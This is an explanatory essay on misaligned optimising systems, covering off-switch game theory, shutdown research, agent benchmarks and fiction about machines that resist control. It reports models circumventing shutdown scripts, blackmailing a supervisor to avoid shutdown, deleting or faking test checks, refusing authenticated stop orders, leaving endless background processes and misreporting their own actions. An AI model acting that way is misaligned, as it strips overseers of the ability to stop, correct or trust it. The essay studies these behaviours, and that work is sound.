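Referees for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), found the paper's proofs sound but questioned its assumptions. One called the setting "too restricted to apply directly to any real RL problem" and said the results relied heavily on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better. Another objected that engineers build AI systems for narrow tasks and test each objective before using it. This is a fair description of most public systems, but the traffic controller also had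 a narrow task, and tests of a smaller version would have missed the blocked ramp.

The assumption of a shared resource fits many public decisions. A city's yearly budget is limited, and so is the supply of donor livers. The UK score for allocating livers has a five-year limit, so it omits the later years a patient could gain. Diminishing returns also seem realistic, since the first ambulance in a district usually matters more than the tenth.

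The assumption that cutting an omitted service always frees resources for the counted ones is less realistic. Suppose a city's score counts ambulance response times but not road repairs. If the roads deteriorate, the ambulances slow down and the score falls, so maintaining the roads helps a program achieve a better score even if it never measures them. An omitted service is most at risk when no counted service depends on it, as could be the case with care for people who rarely use other services.

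People also rarely pursue a written target without considering anything else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract, which can't specify what to do in every situation. Law and social norms help fill the gaps in contracts between people. A budget officer whose target covers two services would normally know not to starve a third of funds. Software will avoid doing so only if someone has built in that constraint. But Robodebt shows that officials, too, can keep pursuing a target when law and decency should have stopped them.

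If somebody has noticed the omission, a minimum standard can partly serve this purpose, as the eight-minute limit did for the ambulance service. With a legal minimum of 2 units, the omission reduces the city's welfare by 0.25 instead of 2.9.

Regular reviews can help even when nobody noticed the omission at first. Suppose the program starts at 4, 4, 4 and takes half a unit a month from the omitted service. Reviewers who check after three months find 4.75, 4.75, 2.5 and a welfare of 4.03. If they wait a year, the service has been at its floor since the eighth month. The right interval therefore depends on how fast the program can move money. A yearly budget review may be too slow for software that makes changes every day.

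Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the objective can bring steady improvement if the system moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the system might give up a huge amount of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. People must also remain able to change the objective, and AI agents that avoid shutdown could prevent them from doing so.

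They also consider a system that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. A city at 2, 4, 6 could move to 3, 3, 6, which raises welfare from 3.87 to 3.99, but it could never reach 4, 4, 4. A referee pointed out that keeping things constant can do harm in a changing world. For example, a system told to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it.

Combining this restriction with regular reviews leads to the best split. At each review, the city names the service where more money would do the most good and the one where it would do the least. The program divides their combined money between them in the way that does the most good and leaves the third service alone. Starting from 1, 5, 6, the split becomes 3.5, 5, 3.5 after the first review and 3.5, 4.25, 4.25, in some order, after the second. Welfare rises from 3.40 to 4.11 and then to 4.15, almost the maximum.

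The same referee objected that choosing the right services requires knowing people's true welfare, and that a city with this knowledge could give the program the correct objective from the start. This is only partly right, because each review requires the city to know which service is most in need now and which can best spare money, which is easier than writing a complete formula. Residents and staff can often tell, if asked. The harder problem is that a service nobody thinks about won't appear on the list.

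### From simulated drivers to real roads

Simulators leave out most of the people who would notice a mistake. The simulated drivers on the blocked ramp follow a formula and wait indefinitely. Real drivers would sound their horns, drive around the obstacle or phone the police, and the operator would probably know within minutes. A controller that made each ramp driver wait three extra minutes might attract no complaints for years, so in practice a mild failure may be more dangerous than the dramatic one in the simulation. The true reward in a simulator is also a formula that somebody wrote. In the pandemic simulator, political cost is one term in a sum, and no voters can remove the government.

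In November 2022, researchers ran the closest real counterpart to the ramp experiment, putting learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 highway in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls it the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. The paper also describes an earlier test on a scale model of a roundabout, where a controller trained with random errors in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without them. This suggests that a controller can depend too closely on a simulator that lacks such errors.

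There seems to be less field evidence for learned traffic signals. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared a learned controller with a well-tuned conventional one, which responds to vehicles as they arrive. In a simulation of one intersection, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel. If delay fell in every direction, the controller didn't speed up the main road by holding a side street on red, as one scored only on overall delay might. But the paper says several problems remain before such systems are ready for real streets, including too little testing under changing traffic.

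*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also reports better results than conventional signals, using real traffic patterns and realistic limits on signal timing. A limit on how long a light can stay red works like the floor in the city budget, because it protects drivers on a quiet side street even when that lowers the score. This study, too, simulated a single isolated intersection. A controller in that setting could clear its own queue by sending cars on to the next junction, where their delay would not count against its score.

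## AI agents that are given control of computer systems

The optimising system here is a language model connected to software tools, together with the people who give it tasks. Somebody writes the goal in ordinary language, such as getting a web server to run, and the agent chooses the steps. Unlike a controller that sets the speed of simulated cars, an agent that types commands into a computer may be able to reach its own off switch, because the program meant to stop it can be a file on the same machine.

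Nate Soares and colleagues described a corrigible agent in 2015, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its four properties. Such an agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures (such as a shutdown button) that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Most of the theory and tests below concern the first property.

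### Why a goal can be a reason to stay switched on

Stephen Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so staying on becomes a step towards whatever else it is meant to do. This is the usual argument for why a system might resist being switched off, and it doesn't assume any survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a small model with one robot and one person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It is built to maximise value for the person, but it is unsure what the person values.

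Suppose the action is worth +10 or −6 to the person, with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone. In general, with a person who never errs, the advantage of waiting is

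Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

U is the value of the action. The first term is how much more waiting is worth than switching off, here 5, and the second is how much more it is worth than acting at once, here 3. The smaller term counts because the robot compares waiting with its best alternative.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can turn negative if the person makes mistakes. In the last column of the table, the person is equally likely to misjudge a good action and a bad one.

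| Chance that the action is good | Value if taken at once | Value if an unerring person may veto it | Error rate above which the robot does better without the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 8.40 | 9.00 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.90 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure would therefore bypass anyone who errs more than about once in 170 decisions. Sometimes this is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But the robot's confidence may be mistaken. If it is 99% sure when the true chance is 50%, and the person errs one time in twenty, it will act at once and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting would have given it 4.6.

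If the person approves every action, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. It does gain by disabling the switch if the person catches every bad action but also blocks more than 60% of the good ones. A system that would bypass a stricter supervisor could therefore show no sign of resistance under a lax one.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

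Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

π′ is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and only the loss remains. The switch is then like lightning, and the robot never gains by exposing itself to it.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates that a robot that is certain defers only to a rational person, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a fallible person, a robot must have some uncertainty to keep its off switch, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

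The model depends heavily on the robot having the same goal as the person. A program trained to raise a fixed score, such as the average speed of traffic, treats that score as the true objective, and a veto only lowers the score, even when the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information, and then decide for itself.

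### What a stop request tells the system

Thorstad thinks arguments that AI agents will resist being switched off need much stronger assumptions to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop when its actions were leading to human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Omohundro considers one goal at a time, but an agent may have several, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one goal while damaging another. Whether the agent resists then depends on what its goals are and how it weighs them, which his argument does not specify.

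Thorstad makes a related point about a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop it from being pressed. Thorstad replies that this describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

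The off-switch numbers show when this reply works. Suppose the person errs one time in ten and has just asked the robot to stop. If the robot had thought the action equally likely to be good or bad, the request should lower its estimate of the chance that the action is good to 10%. Going ahead would then be worth −4.4, so the robot stops. If it had been 99% sure the action was good, its estimate falls only to about 92%, and going ahead still looks worth 8.7. An agent that learns from the request will therefore obey only if it wasn't too confident beforehand, or if it values obedience for its own sake.

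A second theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns situations that an agent never met in training. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have produced the right behaviour in training. For every set that favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping two of the rewards gives another set that favours carrying on, at least for an agent that cares enough about the long run. If there are many ways to carry on, sets that favour shutdown become a small minority. Thorstad objects that training carries over to new cases far better than the theorem assumes, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. That is a good reason to reject the assumption that all the sets are equally likely, but tests are still needed to find out how well current models have learned to obey stop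 requests.

Designs that remove the incentive can reduce a system's performance. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to collect coins on a grid while showing no preference between a shorter and a longer run. The programs learned this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such a program gives up coins whenever extra time would be useful. If the short run offers one coin and the long run a hundred, it still picks each half the time and averages about 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning, since it compares a program only with the best result for a run of the same length.

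### Seven models as system administrators

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested agents on work that resembles maintaining a real service. They gave seven language models control of an isolated Linux computer and a queue of ten jobs, such as configuring a server or finding the process that was slowing the machine down. The models could see the names of all the jobs and got test results as they worked. Each model went through the queue ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs.

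The benchmark tests for power-seeking, defined as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the job requires. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself full administrator rights. The four test conditions were a threat that the model would be terminated if fewer than 70% of its tests passed, a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts, both, and neither.

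Another language model judged the logs and flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these flags. After a statistical correction for the judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from 0% to 5.56%. The other two columns in the table are the judge's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Specification gaming means satisfying the tests without doing the job.

| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Specification gaming | Resistance to a change of goal |
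|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

The threat of termination didn't raise the rate of power-seeking. The judge flagged 2.0% of jobs with neither the threat nor the warning and 1.0% with the threat alone, a difference of seven jobs. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high figure came from confusion. It would finish a job, see the name of the next one in the queue, guess what was wanted and start on it. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes finished its job, noticed that its pass rate was just under 70%, and went back to repair earlier failures to avoid termination. Azarm and colleagues count this as self-preservation, and the model's stated reasoning supports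 that reading. But the threat also encouraged it to repair the failures, and the model made no attempt to hide what it was doing.

The low totals depend partly on the assumption that the judge missed no cases. The reviewers first checked 51 jobs that the judge had passed as harmless, then some more. They found no missed cases and treated all 2,749 unflagged jobs as harmless. Even with no misses in a sample of 51, the true miss rate could be nearly 6%, or about 160 jobs, which is four times the number of confirmed cases. The larger sample narrows this range. The judge also caught every run in a separate test in which the researchers told a model to seek power, but those were blatant cases, which are the easiest to recognise.

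Specification gaming was more common in the two GPT models. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server, then deleted the script that checked its work. (A turn is a single step in which the model can run a command.) GPT-5 mini, unable to build a database program, made a fake one that returned the answers the tests expected. Grok 4 Fast misbehaved least, apparently because it gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns. It never completed more than 43% of its tests. Across all the models, power-seeking appeared in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. An operator who tests an agent only on easy jobs could therefore think it safer than it is.

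The last column of the table is the most relevant to shutdown. During some jobs, the researchers used a security alert to tell the model to abandon its work. The alert included an authentication code that the model had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts at deception because they arrived as user messages instead of system messages. The researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a digitally signed order, although no system for signing orders existed. Grok 4 treated the alerts as attempts to override its safety instructions, and did so twice as often under the threat of termination.

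Azarm and colleagues score these refusals separately from power-seeking, which is reasonable, since the models said they distrusted the sender. An agent that runs a pumping station shouldn't obey everyone who claims to be in charge. But the operators had given the right code, and for them the result was the same as defiance. The alert was only a message, and nothing in the results suggests that an agent could have stopped the researchers from shutting down the computer it was working on. An operator would therefore want a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its agreement.

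### Short tasks that left permanent changes

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test of six AI agents. The agents ran on their own virtual machines, with email, long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Twenty AI researchers talked to them by email and on the chat service Discord, and tried to make them fail. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, so the eleven cases they describe don't show how often agents fail.

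A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to watch its own files until they stopped changing. Ash checked for about three minutes and finished properly. The researcher then asked it to keep updating a file with the time of its last check, and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. It left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

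The same researcher asked Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. This was a trivial amount of text, roughly the length of a short novel. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. On a machine that runs a public service, though, a forgotten program that writes to a file every few minutes can eventually fill a disk or block a repair.

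The agents did what somebody asked and didn't set an end point, which isn't evidence that they wanted to keep going. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents rarely used their opportunities to act without prompting, and that scheduled jobs often failed to start at all. The effect can still resemble resistance to direction, because telling an agent to stop would presumably not end a program it had started separately, and the owner may not know that the program exists.

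An owner who relies on the agent's reports might not find out. In another case, Ash tried to protect a researcher's secret by resetting its own email software, which cut off its access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash did obey its owner when he intervened directly. It had promised an angry researcher for more than an hour that it would leave the chat server, but it dropped the promise as soon as the owner told it to stay.

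### The shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025

Two earlier tests did more to make shutdown a public issue. In one, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

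The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

In Anthropic's test, its model Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which implied that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This test measures something different from Palisade's, because the models in Palisade's test mostly carried on with a task they had been given, whereas Claude 4 took a harmful action that was not part of an ordinary office assistant's job.

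### Contrived scenarios, unclear orders and role-play

Critics of the Palisade test say that the models were given conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and had to guess which took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind supported this reading with their own version of the test, in which three leading models stopped resisting completely when the instructions either explained how to comply or gave the reason for the shutdown. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

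These are good reasons not to infer a general wish to survive. They are less reassuring for someone who has to stop an agent in an emergency and may have no time to explain why or reword the order. *SysAdmin* is less open to the charge of ambiguity, because the models had received the authentication code in advance. But its alerts were unclear in another way, because an agent couldn't easily tell an operator from an impostor who had learned the code. Both tests suggest that whether a model stops depends heavily on how it receives the order.

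The blackmail scenario is easier to dismiss as contrived, because the affair, the deadline and the helpful emails leave the model few other things to do with the information. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, note that Anthropic's study used a few handwritten scenarios. They automatically generated a larger set, with nothing malicious in the input, and tested 21 agents. Harmful choices were common across the models, and safety instructions and filters were unstable or had limited effect.

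One example is set in an overwhelmed hospital. An agent that summarises patient records has two tools, one of which uploads data to an outside service. When asked what it could do to deal with the next batch, the agent proposes sending the records to that service because it would be faster. This is much closer to ordinary public work than blackmail is, and sacrificing privacy for speed is a familiar problem. However, asking an agent what it could do prompts it to list its options, and the bad option is conspicuous when there are only two tools.

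Chen and colleagues also found that the rate of harmful choices depended strongly on the character the model had been told to play and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real. This supports the suspicion that some models act out a story about a dangerous machine. A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Azarm and colleagues reviewed their transcripts for signs that models suspected a test, but a model can adjust its behaviour without mentioning its suspicion.

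Because of role-play, the measured rates may therefore be too high or too low. The behaviour can still do harm. If an agent connected to a real mailbox sends a threat because the situation resembles a thriller, the recipient still gets the threat. *Agents of Chaos* avoids part of this problem because its background programs ran on a real server and an agent's owner lost the use of a real email setup, although the people who provoked the failures knew they were in an experiment.

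### Agents in grid and utility work

None of these tests put an agent in charge of a public service. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposed and actual uses of agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. It describes agents as able to create new sequences of actions and change tactics while running, unlike traditional automation. The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025, for example, each compared a voltage with a fixed number. Engineers can check such settings against one another in advance if the settings are known, but they can't list every sequence of commands an agent might compose.

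The survey finds the same four gaps in all the fields it covers. Agents lack safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and there is no standard way to test whether they can be trusted. Few systems combine mathematical verification with monitoring during operation, and human oversight is inadequate. Al-Refai and colleagues want agents to detect when they are operating outside the conditions they were designed for and switch to a safe state. They also want logs that reveal tampering and clear ways for people to override decisions. They note that the European Union's AI Act makes transparency and human oversight central to the responsible use of high-risk systems.

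The off-switch game gives a rough guide to which actions should wait for a person's approval. Waiting was worth 5 and acting at once was worth 2, so waiting is better only if the delay reduces its value by less than 3. In the Iberian blackout, any human veto would have come too late, so protection that must act that fast needs limits that people set and test beforehand. An agent's plan for the next day's switching or for a change to relay settings can wait an hour for an engineer to review it, and a mistake in such a plan could affect every later response.

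The background programs in *Agents of Chaos* suggest that agents should also need approval for anything that continues after a task ends. A utility could require each new process, account or scheduled job to have a named owner and an expiry date. The engineer who reviews each request needs enough time and information to recognise a bad one.

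## Stories about machines that run society

Long before anyone could build them, fiction writers described machines that carry on after people want them to stop. A story can trace the consequences of one instruction or one lost skill over decades, which no experiment has done, but it is not evidence of what a real system would do, because its author chooses the outcome. Each of the fictional optimising systems in this section supplies or defends a whole society.

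### "The Machine Stops": a world that can't repair itself

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where nearly everyone lives alone in an identical underground room. The Machine delivers food, air, music, medicine and a bed at the press of a button, and people talk through screens. Vashti gives ten-minute lectures on music from her armchair. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants to see her in person.

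Nobody in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" states the Machine's objective, but it was presumably to keep people comfortable. Over time, people have adapted to the Machine rather than having it serve their needs. All beds are the same size because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Air-ships fly almost empty because it is easier to keep the service going than to stop it. The authorities even kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, because they believe strong people would be unhappy living in the Machine.

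In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft and bursts through the seal at the top to reach the surface. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, closes the gap in the tunnel. It then sends up long white worms that drag him back underground, along with ferns, brushwood and everything else that will move. In the following years the Central Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to survive outside.

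In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the engineers who understood the whole Machine are long dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them. When Vashti's music develops gasping noises, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee. She learns that complaints to the Central Committee have to go through the committee she is complaining about. After a while she stops noticing the gasps, and other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater, so the number of complaints would have fallen even though the faults remained.

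In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the power station works, although it is in France. Communication breaks down, followed by the light and the air. Vashti and Kuno find each other among the dying, and he tells her that people still live on the surface. She expects some fool to start the Machine again. Kuno replies that humanity has learnt its lesson, just before a falling air-ship destroys the city.

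Hardly anyone in Forster's story tries to stop the Machine, and an order to stop it would have killed nearly everyone. This is an example of resistance through dependence, in which a system is hard to shut down because people rely on it. The Washington Metro had kept its old software to fall back on, but the people in the story had got rid of the respirators they used to visit the surface.

According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored the story for much of the twentieth century or treated it as a youthful folly, but its world now seems unsettlingly like ours. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads it as a story of technological alienation and connects it with screen culture. Kohn (1996), in *The Machine Stops*, emphasises Kuno's protest against a loss of authenticity. Kuno's speeches support these readings, and the mourning in the last pages is more for the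 neglected human body than for the engineering. But loneliness doesn't cause the collapse, and an equally lonely society with properly trained engineers might have lasted for centuries.

### "Autofac": a stopping condition that nobody can meet

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. In the text on Fandom's *Autofac* page, a network of automatic factories has supplied the survivors of a world war for five years. The factories mine raw materials, make goods and deliver them in driverless trucks. Now that the war has ended, the survivors want to run industry themselves. But the Institute of Applied Cybernetics, which used to control the network, never passed on the commands for doing so, because the war destroyed its lines of communication.

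A man called O'Neill leads the attempts to get through to the local factory, near Kansas City.

| What the settlers do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Smash a delivery | The truck unloads an identical one |
| Put the goods back on the truck | The truck unloads them again |
| Spit out the milk and report that it is "pizzled", a word O'Neill has made up | The factory can't interpret the complaint and sends a machine that can talk |
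| Say that they would rather go without milk | The machine answers that its instructions call milk essential |
| Say that the war is over and ask the network to shut down | The machine states the condition for shutting down |
| Smash the machine | A repair team collects the pieces, and a duplicate comes in |

The network will shut down when its production "merely duplicates outside production". This rule was sensible in wartime, when people could have starved if a factory stopped too early. But suppose a settlement needs 100 litres of milk a day. The factory stops making milk once people can get 100 litres elsewhere. There are no cows left, and the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk. People therefore can't produce any milk until the network gives up some equipment, which it won't do until they are already producing some.

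The rule uses what people currently make as a proxy for whether they could manage by themselves. The network's monopoly keeps their production at zero whether or not they could. Its sampling accurately shows no outside production, so the network continues. This is a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing. Perine, one of the settlers, sees the problem and shouts that the machines never give people a chance. A better rule would have been to lend each settlement one dairy plant for a month and measure the result.

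Two other parts of the design make matters worse. The list of human needs is fixed on tape, so telling the network that you don't want something has no effect. The network also has first claim on raw materials. Each factory must stay within its own territory, but nothing limits how much the network as a whole can extract, and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

O'Neill can't change the instructions, so he exploits them. Factories normally ignore one another's vehicles, but they pursue scarce materials relentlessly. The settlers work out from records of unfilled orders that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten. They strip it from surgical instruments, cutting tools and light bulbs, and pile it at a spot equally far from the two factories. Pittsburgh's vehicles arrive first and carry off most of the pile. A Detroit machine then rams one of the carts,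 and both factories send reinforcements and then guns. Other factories join the fighting, and all deliveries to people stop.

Thirteen months later, a projectile from San Francisco destroys what remains of the Kansas City factory. O'Neill had wanted to take over working machinery but finds miles of melted scrap. On a sealed lower level, an assembly line is still running. It fires small metal pellets across the landscape, and each releases microscopic machines that start to build a miniature factory. O'Neill wonders whether some of the pellets could leave the Earth.

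Dick makes it hard to say that the settlers were right to start the war. People who lived too far from any factory had been eating roots and larvae. Without deliveries, the settlements have coarse clothing, ragged wheat fields and horse-drawn carts, and O'Neill asks whether this is what they were after. Still, wheat and cloth count as outside production, which hadn't existed before. The new factories' first samples might show that part of the stopping condition has been met, but the story ends before anyone can find out.

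Philip K. Dick Fans, a website about his work, reports that Dick quarrelled with *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold, over changes to the story, and that five anthologies had reprinted it before his collected stories came out in 1987. Some readers have connected the story with planned obsolescence and the environmental damage from constant production, and others with today's huge warehouses and automated deliveries. The exhausted minerals support the first reading and the driverless truck supports the second, but both leave out the shutdown rule, which the plot depends on. A network could still keep people from taking control of the machines even if it wasted nothing and delivered only what they had ordered.

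### *BLAME!*: a credential that nobody has

In "Autofac", people could meet the condition if they managed to get the equipment. Tsutomu Nihei's manga *BLAME!* (1997 to 2003) has a condition that people can't meet however hard they try, because they would have to be born with the right gene. It is set in a city that automatic builders have extended until its radius is 5.3 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, slightly more than the radius of Jupiter's orbit.

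People once controlled the city through a network called the Netsphere. To enter it safely, a person needs the Net Terminal Gene, an inherited marker that works like a password. The gene has almost disappeared from the population, so nobody can tell the builders to stop. The machines were supposed to serve citizens, but they identify citizens by the gene, and the city's remaining inhabitants don't have it.

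A force called the Safeguard protects the Netsphere from intruders. According to an essay by Opus, the Safeguard's programming became more extreme and violent after the events of a prequel, *NOiSE*, and it now kills anyone who tries to get in without the gene. The city's governing authority wants to restore human control and sends a cyborg named Killy to find someone who still has the gene, which suggests that even the authority can't waive the requirement.

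Checking who is giving orders is a reasonable precaution. The mistake was providing no way to issue a new credential if the old one was lost. GPT-5.2 made a small version of this mistake in *SysAdmin* when it required a signature that nobody could provide. An impostor could also use a recovery procedure, so the designers had to weigh that risk against the chance that every legitimate user would disappear, which must have seemed remote.

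The series explains very little, and Opus notes that much of the explanation it does give comes from Cibo, a scientist who helps Killy. By the last volume she has changed form and may hold the key to saving the city. According to the publisher's summary in Penguin Random House's *BLAME! Series*, Killy continues his endless journey "carrying the embodiment of hope". This ending is more hopeful for the city's inhabitants than Forster's, but nobody has yet regained control of the builders.

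### *Colossus*: a defence system designed to be unstoppable

People lose control of the systems in "Autofac" and *BLAME!* by accident. In *Colossus* (1966), by the British author D. F. Jones, the government removes the off switch on purpose. Colossus is a computer that controls the missiles of the United States of North America. It is meant to defend the country and prevent war by making retaliation certain, so an enemy must not be able to switch it off. But this means the government cannot switch it off either. According to the 1967 notice in Kirkus Reviews, once the machine has started, "no human being can touch Colossus".

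The opening chapter, which BingeBooks reproduces, takes place two days before Colossus is due to start. Its chief designer, Charles Forbin, tells the President that he has begun to worry about side effects. He compares Colossus to an insecticide that caused a plague of a crop pest by killing the pest's natural enemies. People could withdraw the insecticide, he says, but this time "there is no way of walking back". The President replies that he can deal with lesser problems as they arise. He wants to be rid of the responsibility for millions of lives, and he signs the order within minutes.

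Forbin also mentions that Colossus did its own final inspection. His team had found that it was better at this than they were, so they let it work for three days and nights until it was satisfied. Any fault in its judgement could therefore have also affected the inspection.

The Soviet Union then announces a similar machine, Guardian. Colossus asks to communicate with it, which Forbin thinks it shouldn't be able to do, and the two machines exchange information. SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* says that Colossus soon becomes conscious and tries to take over the world. Kirkus Reviews mentions threats and describes people made powerless. Colossus can make such threats credible because it controls the missiles, so it can govern the people who run the farms and factories without running them itself.

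Jones wrote two sequels, in which Martians want the Earth's oxygen and religious sects worship Colossus. According to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, by the end of the trilogy Forbin has died and Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. The sequels weaken the first book's warning, according to SF Encyclopedia.

In the first chapter of the first novel, people lose control of Colossus before it wants anything. If it had mistaken a flock of birds for an attack, nobody could have stopped it. Reviewers received the novel as a thriller about man against machine, and Hachette Australia, one of its publishers, quotes the *New York Times* calling it "horrifying". Summaries of the novel and the 1969 film instead emphasise the moment when the computer develops a will of its own. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says that in the film it develops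 ambitions and ignores all commands.

### "The Evitable Conflict": mistakes that may be deliberate

The last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), "The Evitable Conflict", is set in 2052. Four huge computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region. They decide where factories should be and how much each should produce, and people follow their advice because it works. As robots, they must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

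Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed some small failures. Steel is in surplus, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little, and a food plant in Tientsin, China, has laid off workers. Waste in the Eastern Region is still below a tenth of one per cent of turnover, but it was closer to a thousandth of one per cent in the Machines' first years.

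Byerley goes through the possible explanations with Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour. The first is a fault in the Machines, which their makers say is impossible. No person can check this, because mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to design a more complex one, and repeated this for ten steps. The second is bad data. An official assures Byerley that a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. Someone would have to invent an entire consistent set of false data to get past this check.

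The remaining explanation is disobedience, and Byerley thinks the Society for Humanity is responsible. The Society is a group of powerful people who dislike taking orders from Machines, and some of its members are connected with several of the failures.

| Failure | Connection with the Society | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient rival opens in the same city as an iodine plant, and the Machine gives the plant no warning | Its manager, Rama Vrasayana, is a member | He takes a lesser job at the rival |
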